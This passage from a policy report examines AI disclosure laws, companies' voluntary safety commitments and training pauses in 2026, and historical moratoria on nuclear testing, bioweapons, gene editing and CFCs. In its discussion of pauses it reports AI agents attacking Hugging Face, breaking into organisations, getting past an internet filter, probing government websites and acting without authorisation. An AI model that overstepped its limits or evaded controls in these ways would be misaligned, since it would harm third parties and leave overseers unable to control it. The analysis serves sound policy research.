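Disclosure laws probably change little at companies that already published safety frameworks, since the laws copied those frameworks. They should matter more for companies that had done less, and for any company that wants to weaken its promises. Under SB 53, a large developer can still make a material change to its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Measuring the law's effect would require comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, and too few frontier developers exist to do that.

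California's SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the attack counted as a reportable incident. The law covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack caused neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Records based on this definition will be incomplete, because it leaves doubt about one of the most serious known failures of control. California's first public summary of reports is due in 2027.

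SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, and evidence from another industry suggests that the details of an audit rule matter a lot. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, where the law already required pollution audits. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI audit law that lets developers choose and pay their auditors would repeat the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. AI auditors would also have a harder job, because pollution can be measured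 with an instrument and the chance that a model escapes human control can't.

Regulators could check whether companies' conduct is changing by tracking how often a failed test makes a company postpone or alter a model, how long companies take to report incidents, and how many incidents outsiders discover first. GovAI's dataset records only whether and why releases were late in Europe, and it doesn't distinguish a delay that fixed a dangerous fault from one caused by a slow legal department.

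### Incumbents and misfires

Critics say regulation protects large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a small company pays more in proportion to its size. Evidence from the GDPR partly supports this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside services they used, such as advertising and analytics. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer of these services for EU visitors. They mostly kept the biggest providers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where regulators were strictest.

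The AI statutes try to avoid this by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties. In GovAI's data, regulation also affected the largest companies, and Meta had the highest rate of delayed or withheld releases, about 26 percent in the EU. Official discretion may be the bigger danger for competition, because a company on good terms with officials could gain months on one that isn't, however safe their models are. After the June events, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

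Rules can also restrict the wrong models. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government withdrew a heavily safeguarded model because of a capability that much weaker models also had, and left those models on sale. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) warns that Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards and are harder for Western regulators to reach. No government can recall such a model once people have downloaded it.

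The best reply is that the Fable 5 order went wrong because it followed no rule. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption long used published thresholds, such as key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. With a similar threshold for AI, companies would know in advance which models need a review. That threshold would be harder to write, because anyone can check the length of a key, but experts disagree about how dangerous a model is even after examining it.

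## What companies' voluntary commitments and pauses have done

In a voluntary commitment, the company, not a lawmaker, sets the terms and can later change them. The leading AI companies have made such commitments since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work for weeks at a time. The leading companies have kept their less demanding promises fairly well but have retreated from the most demanding one, which was to stop if safety fell behind.

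### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House about testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

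The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters in a race because a thief gets the leader's work for nothing. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but this can't be right. Nobody met more than two of the three indicators, so five companies could have raised the average to 21 percent at most.)

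A zero means only that a company published no evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. The average score for watermarking audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but doing so also helps them sell those models.

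Even an accurate score would not measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, though both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. None of the eight commitments limited speed, so a company could have scored 100 percent while developing AI as fast as it could.

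The commitments from the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that named intolerable levels of risk. They also made the much more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Four more companies joined later. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, about three in five of the signatories.

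### The promise to stop

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. In July 2026, seven experts assessed nine companies in six categories for FLI. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, no company got an A in any category, and FLI considered the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate". The overall grades included a C+ for Anthropic, a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D+ for Meta, and an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral (Min, 2026, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*).

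FLI campaigns for stricter rules. Its graders also relied partly on a survey that Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer, so the lowest grades may partly reflect missing responses. FLI also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. This finding is easier to check because it concerns public documents.

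Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included an unconditional pledge to pause if its safety measures were inadequate. The version that took effect that day dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that its rivals would not stop, so pausing alone would leave them to develop the most advanced AI.

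This is the same argument as in the two-lab example, and it is a good one if the rivals are less careful. But the change weakens the pledge. The old policy promised a pause even when pausing would set Anthropic back, while the new one promises it only when Anthropic is far enough ahead. This resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a leader is only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom hold.

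Another promise is still in place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He gives no test for this condition, and Anthropic itself would decide whether it had been met.

### Six stops in one year

Companies held back some work in 2026, including work that made money. OpenAI described its August halt in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The other rows of the table draw on reports from NDTV and the Press Trust of India, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

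| Company and start | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Its Mythos model's hacking ability | General release of Mythos | About four months | Access for a few trusted organisations from April |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude's break-ins at three organisations | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Other training |
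| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to ready its latest models for release | Two weeks; longer for its largest planned run | Release plans for GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers on September 3 |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that got round an internet filter | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Not stated | Work on less capable models |
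| OpenAI, late September | Unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of that model | Open-ended | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of its next flagship | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

Two of these stops, the delay to Mythos and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, mainly affected deployment. The others affected development, which no law discussed so far has clearly slowed.

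OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but did not quantify that cost or give the pause's length. It also complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

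Amodei had argued for a slower pace on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons: AI is increasingly building the next AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a fanatical collective. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

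Anthropic's own delay is six weeks, which is 6 to 12 percent of the time Amodei wants. On November 30 he announced that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities, would start in January instead of November. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The company is at least using the time for safety and security work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up part of the lost time.

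Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will use it only for safety and security research, not to make future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend that period. Both are versions of the lag rule from the AI Futures Project, which proposed nine months. Anthropic's wait is about a twentieth of that, and the legal requirement would be between a fifth and a third.

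Outsiders can confirm very little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The critic still believes the company delayed something, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its October 26 share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

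It is just as hard to establish what companies lost through these delays. Amodei wrote in October that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes the same day, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay.

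### Did rivals slow down?

Rivals quickly agreed with Amodei in September. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, which also calls for agreements between companies and between countries to limit the speed of AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis also expressed support, but that Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

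No rival publicly matched the six-week delay. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing shared standards, but did not announce a new delay. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases are weak evidence that Google ignored the calls to slow down, since it may have trained the models before those calls. It would be far more informative to know when companies start training and what share of their compute they use for it, but they rarely publish either.

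Theory doesn't settle whether rivals slow down or speed up when one company holds back. In Gan's model of the domestic race, companies compete for a commercial prize, and those that lose still keep something of value. With three companies, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a loser keeps, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline puts the prize at exactly three times, so a little restraint doesn't change the rivals' speed. Drastic restraint does slow them somewhat, as the simulations of domestic rules showed. In the same model, if one of three evenly matched companies finishes six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 31 percent. Real executives seem to fear a larger loss, or they would delay more often.

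Capability indexes can't yet show whether pauses have slowed AI progress. A pause could only flatten an index of the best score so far, and such an index already rises in jumps as companies release new models. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rises 14 to 16 points a year, so a two-week halt would hold it back by about half a point and a six-week delay by less than two points. METR's November estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months shows no slowdown, but it is based on models that companies trained before the September pause.

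METR's study of Anthropic found that in October, after the summer pauses, the company was still improving its models about twice as fast as before. If it stopped completely for six weeks of every year, its average pace would still be almost 1.8 times the old one.

Another reason these pauses are poor natural experiments is that most of them followed incidents, which are more likely at companies with powerful models and little supervision of their agents. Those companies are also likely to be progressing fastest, so comparing them with companies that did not pause could make pauses look harmless to progress, or even helpful. The companies that did not pause are also a bad comparison group because the same incidents may have changed what they did. Amodei urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. By late September, Google and Meta had also disclosed break-ins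 by their models.

Anthropic's November delay avoids the first problem, since no incident caused it. But the company chose the timing, and companies are most likely to volunteer for a delay when it hurts them least. The embedded evaluators could make the next case easier to study by recording when a company planned to start a training run, when it did start, and how much compute it used in the meantime.

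### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, assign staff to check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee review the findings. The companies also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards.

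The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish the audit results. The signatories say it may make sense to put the steps into law later, but even then each company could still set its own pace.

Gan's model predicts no slowdown because an audit changes neither the prize nor the odds of winning it, so companies have as much reason to hurry as before. An audit can still reduce risk by improving safety work, but companies then use part of the gain to move faster. Suppose audits made safety research 25 percent more productive. If companies kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would raise the share of compute they use for research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent and about a quarter of the benefit would be lost.

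The prediction follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that an audit never stops anyone, but in practice a bad result might. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and an outside auditor who reports to a board committee would be harder to overrule. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that outside evaluators can also shorten the time in which a company gets ahead without its rivals knowing. This works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, and the accord does not require anyone to tell them.

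Companies also face a legal obstacle to agreeing on speed by themselves. According to Gan, the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. So competitors can't agree among themselves, without legal risk, to a limit that binds them all, which is the kind of commitment that would slow the race in Gan's model.

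### The chemical industry's experience

The American chemical industry has also tried self-regulation, and for long enough to measure the results. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association responded by launching a programme called Responsible Care in the United States in 1989. Members had to adopt codes of conduct on safety and pollution, but the association did not punish those that fell short.

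Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with chemical companies that had not joined. Members did not improve faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the good reputation and leave the effort to others.

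Companies chose whether to join, so the members may have differed from other companies in ways that the emissions data did not capture. Still, the study had a comparison group and a yearly measure of harm, and nobody has either for AI. Nearly all the leading American AI developers signed the accord, which leaves few outsiders to compare them with, and no one can measure catastrophe risk the way they can measure emissions.

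Like Responsible Care, the accord has shared standards and no penalties. It is stronger in that it calls for outside auditors, which Responsible Care did not require in the years that King and Lenox studied. How much the auditors help will depend on who selects and pays them, as it did in the Gujarat experiment.

### Why commitments might still help

Amodei calls his case for commitments a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them, and it uses recruitment to put pressure on companies that don't. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Nobody has tested this claim, and Amodei has an interest in promoting his company, but the mechanism is plausible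 because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

The history of embedded evaluators fits his account. Anthropic committed to them on its own on September 12, OpenAI soon did the same, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord that calls for independent outside evaluation. Safety frameworks took a similar but longer path, starting as company policies, then entering the Seoul commitments and later the laws of California and New York. Commitments also produce lasting tools. A secure computing cluster or a misuse filter that engineers build during a pause remains useful afterward, and a regulator can later require one knowing that it works.

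Bad practices can spread in the same way. FLI fears that when leading companies weaken their red lines, others will feel pressure to lower their standards. So far, the promises that have spread have mostly been easy to keep, such as publishing a framework or giving an evaluator access. Promises to stop have become weaker, and no other company has copied the six-week delay.

Amodei concedes that his Race to the Top strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that follows the strategy has to keep building frontier models to set an example with them. Its commitments may make each model safer, but its effort to stay ahead may also lead to dangerous capabilities sooner. No study has compared the two effects.

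The companies no longer claim that promises are enough. OpenAI wants shared standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, so that no company is at a disadvantage for being cautious. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI leaves open what the government's role would be and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

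Amodei wants a law that blocks companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until they have adequate safeguards, and he says that only legislation can ensure wide compliance. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that expensive rules would let incumbents set the terms of their own market, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator in check. A law could still make a pause apply to Anthropic's rivals, which the company says in its February policy it cannot do alone.

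## What past moratoria in science and weapons did

Nobody has yet tried a pause in AI that binds every competitor. But scientists and governments have halted other kinds of dangerous work, and most of those halts are old enough to judge. Six of the best known had very different results.

| What stopped | How long it held | Who broke it | Delay | Did the danger fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–1976 | Seven months, then strict rules | Nobody known | Months, up to two years for some work | Hardly, since there turned out to be little danger |
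| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | 34 months | The Soviet Union | Up to three years, followed by a surge | Only while it lasted |
| Biological weapons, by a treaty signed in 1972 | Not at all in the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union and Iraq | None visible in the Soviet programme | Unknown |
| US funding of gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | 38 months | Nobody known | Up to three years for 11 projects | Unknown |
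| Heritable gene editing, since 2015 | Three years to the first breach | One Chinese scientist | Years, and continuing | Probably, for the children concerned |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, since 1987 | Still in force | Producers in eastern China, after 2012 | Permanent phase-out | Yes, by a large amount |

### Three halts in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species (recombinant DNA). Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying tumour genes might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on some of these experiments. Time's *Doomsday* explains that the request covered only the experiments they thought most dangerous, such as those with animal tumour viruses.

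The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the final rules in July 1976. For riskier experiments, they required a strain of bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, and it slowed progress only briefly.

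The case shows that competing scientists can stop when asked. It is poor evidence that stopping prevents disasters, because the danger was largely imaginary. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that hundreds of millions of later experiments caused no documented harm to public health. The claim that everyone complied can also cover only scientists who worked openly, because the Soviet Union had by then secretly decided to use genetic engineering for weapons. Its biologists were probably too far behind to do the banned experiments, but outsiders would not have known if they had done them.

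The United States paused some gain-of-function research, which can make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, by withholding funding rather than seeking scientists' consent. In October 2014 the government stopped funding such research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. This halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals individually.

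That pause left privately funded and foreign laboratories free to continue, and its boundary was hard to draw. In 2016 the NIH decided that work it was funding on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the pause, which critics still dispute. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that one of the halted experiments would have started a pandemic, so the amount of risk the pause removed is unknown.

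Only a norm restrained heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA that a child will pass on. An international summit declared in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to try it before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In the five years after his conviction, no one else was publicly confirmed to have done the same. The norm survived because the harm was confined to a few children and the breach gave other scientists no reason to catch up. A single breach of an AI pause could cause much wider harm and give other developers a reason to catch up.

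### The nuclear test moratorium

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, which put the United States under heavy pressure to follow, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

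In early 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume nuclear testing because they thought the moratorium was delaying new weapons, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. A panel of experts also recommended resuming if the Geneva talks made no timely progress. The Soviet Union resumed first. It announced on August 30, 1961 that it would test again, and had exploded three devices by September 5, when President Kennedy ordered American underground tests. A Soviet negotiator later explained that the United States had been ahead and that his country could not let it keep that advantage.

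The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* show what happened to the tests themselves:

| Country | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All four | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 |

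The three countries that had stopped testing nuclear weapons carried out 246 tests in the 16 months after the moratorium collapsed, or about 15 a month, compared with fewer than ten a month in 1958. One test, in October 1961, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the largest man-made explosion. Weapon designers had kept working during the halt, so they had a backlog of designs to try. This is the closest historical parallel to the overhang that critics of an AI pause expect.

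Whether the moratorium reduced testing depends on the baseline. There were 252 tests from 1959 to 1962. If countries had kept testing at the 1958 rate, there would have been 464, so the halt prevented 212. At the 1957 rate there would have been 220, fewer than the actual number, so the halt prevented none. The 1958 rate may be too high a baseline, because governments had a reason to hurry before the halt. But the number of tests had been rising steeply for years, so the record cannot show how much of the 1958 increase was a rush.

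The moratorium may have helped indirectly, by keeping the three governments in talks. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty ended most atmospheric testing and its fallout. It didn't slow weapons development much, since the tests moved underground, and every year from 1964 to 1970 had more tests than 1957. How much credit the moratorium deserves for the treaty is a matter of judgement, because the talks continued under Kennedy after it ended, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave him and Khrushchev a new reason to agree.

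### The treaty that the Soviet Union ignored

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 and had its stocks destroyed in front of journalists. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in April 1972. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership was secretly starting a much larger programme, which *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates to a decision made between 1969 and 1971. The programme violated the treaty for more than 20 years. It employed up to 65,000 people at its height, according to Wikiwand's *Soviet biological weapons program*.

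The American halt did not reassure the Soviet government. Soviet officials who visited a former weapons laboratory in 1972 complained that their tour was superficial, and the KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still at work. An earlier deception by the United States had made the KGB's claim easier to believe. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a covert campaign in the late 1960s that falsely hinted at a secret American programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the campaign a "horrendous mistake".

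Fear of the Americans was one motive for the Soviet bioweapons programme, and research funding was another. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to win support for the programme, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology and saw that the military would provide it. Colleagues remembered him saying that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal.

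The treaty had no system of inspection, and even a deadly accident did not settle whether the Soviet Union was complying. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. American intelligence analysts blamed the military the following year, but Soviet officials insisted that the outbreak was natural, and some independent American experts thought the evidence against them was thin. President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible only in 1992 (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The denial lasted 13 years despite the deaths, and a forbidden AI training run that harmed nobody would be much easier to deny.

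The treaty may still have kept other countries from building such weapons, but nobody can count programmes that never began.

### The treaty that worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited and later banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls. The treaty's scientific panel expects the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

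The Montreal Protocol is also the only one of the six cases with a decent estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Because chemists know how CFCs break down ozone, NASA scientists could simulate a world without the treaty, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. There is no comparable theory for estimating how likely an advanced AI system is to escape human control.

The treaty also survived cheating. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others then traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. Monitoring stations could detect the violation from far away, and the government had little reason to defend violators who wanted to make cheaper foam.

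### Why some held, and where AI stands

Having few participants seems to matter less than one might expect. The test moratorium had only three and collapsed, while the Montreal Protocol has nearly 200 and still holds. It helped the Protocol that a few dozen companies made most of the chemicals. Similarly, one agency paid for most American recombinant DNA research and could withhold its grants. AI has few leading developers and very few makers of advanced chips, which helps. But no single funder can stop the developers by withholding money, and open-weight models follow the leading ones within months.

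Visible breaches still happened, but they did less damage than hidden ones. The United States knew about the Soviet nuclear tests within days and could respond, whereas the biological programme grew in secret for two decades. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that the two sides could detect without inspections, because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union offered at most three a year, and the United States asked for eight to ten. Frontier AI falls between nuclear tests and biological weapons in how easily outsiders can monitor it. Large data centres and new chips are about as easy to watch as chemical plants, but what runs on the chips is much better hidden, which is why outsiders could not verify Anthropic's delay. The 1963 precedent suggests that governments would limit chips and large data centres and leave research alone. AI work might then move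 towards small experiments and better algorithms, as nuclear testing moved underground.

The cases differ most clearly in how much the work was worth to those giving it up. Governments broke two of the six halts, and each of those governments thought it was behind in something vital to its security. The Americans could give up biological weapons easily because they saw little military use for them. Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would work for newer disputes, which often involve economic self-interest and deep ethical conflict. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974, although Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method during the moratorium.

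Strong incentives to develop AI make a moratorium harder to sustain. Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into it, and governments see it as a source of power over their rivals. Some military projects that governments abandoned, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, required years of heavy spending before they could be useful, whereas AI companies can sell almost every model they build on the way to a more dangerous one.

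Stopping is easier when there is a substitute. Industry found other chemicals to replace CFCs, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead of editing them. Substitutes may also explain why a later halt to nuclear testing has lasted so much longer. As of October 2025, Russia had not tested since 1990 and the United States had not tested since 1992, partly because computer simulations and smaller experiments can now do much of what full tests did. An AI company can support itself with its existing models during a pause, as Anthropic is doing, but a government that wants a decisive lead over its rival has no substitute for a more powerful system.

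Researchers are also more likely to accept a halt if they can see how it will end. Berg and his colleagues promised a conference, which met within seven months, and the gain-of-function pause led to a review process. The nuclear test moratorium had no agreed terms for what would happen if the talks failed. Lawmakers could easily write an end date or conditions for lifting the halt into an AI moratorium, but finding a test that shows when it is safe to resume would be much harder. The strictest level of the recombinant DNA rules required laboratories to check that the weakened bacteria were safe by feeding them to animals. An AI system can't be checked so simply if it can recognise a test and behave well during it.

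### Is restraint rare, or easy to forget?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people underestimate how often the world turns down a technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical worries have slowed, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. For about three decades, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills some 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Nobody opposed penicillin, yet 11 years passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery in 1928 and the first serious attempt to make it into a drug.

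There may also be many little-known cases of restraint, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace. Few people remember that Edward Teller wanted a bomb of ten gigatons, or that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons without a treaty. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most ended without a bomb.

Sceptics reply that states have rarely forgone a technology they thought would give them great power over their rivals. Much of Grace's list does not answer this, because no country expected to dominate another by cloning people, and several of her examples are technologies that the world slowed down but still uses. The abandoned nuclear programmes are better evidence, but many of those states got some of the protection they wanted from an ally with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union,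 which had no such protector, built tens of thousands of warheads. But the pressure to continue is not always as strong as sceptics suppose. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds from the archives that Britain was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied hard for it.

Six cases are too few to settle this, because five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and almost any theory about which ones matter will fit six examples. These six are also famous for succeeding or for failing spectacularly. It is also often unclear why a technology was dropped. A government that gives up a weapon because it probably won't work has shown no restraint, but its decision can look like restraint from outside. To avoid this problem, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*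 collects only cases where someone passed up substantial value because of harm that would mainly have fallen on others.

An AI catastrophe would also harm the people who caused it, and Grace makes this central to her case. If a superintelligence would probably kill its builders, it is worthless to them, and leaving it unbuilt takes no more self-sacrifice than not eating sand, as long as they believe the danger is real. Governments, by contrast, expected nuclear tests and germ weapons to make them safer. The argument is weaker when developers think the risk is lower. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and thinks a rival will run the same risk anyway, may still think it worth racing to build one.

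## Expert surveys, conditional forecasts and policy games

Past moratoria can't show how much an AI rule would lower the risk, so some researchers survey experts, collect forecasts of the risk with and without a policy, or have people play the governments and companies in a game.

### Epidemic risk with and without safeguards

The clearest example concerns epidemics rather than superintelligence. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Each estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the estimate under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which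 ran the study, reports these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |
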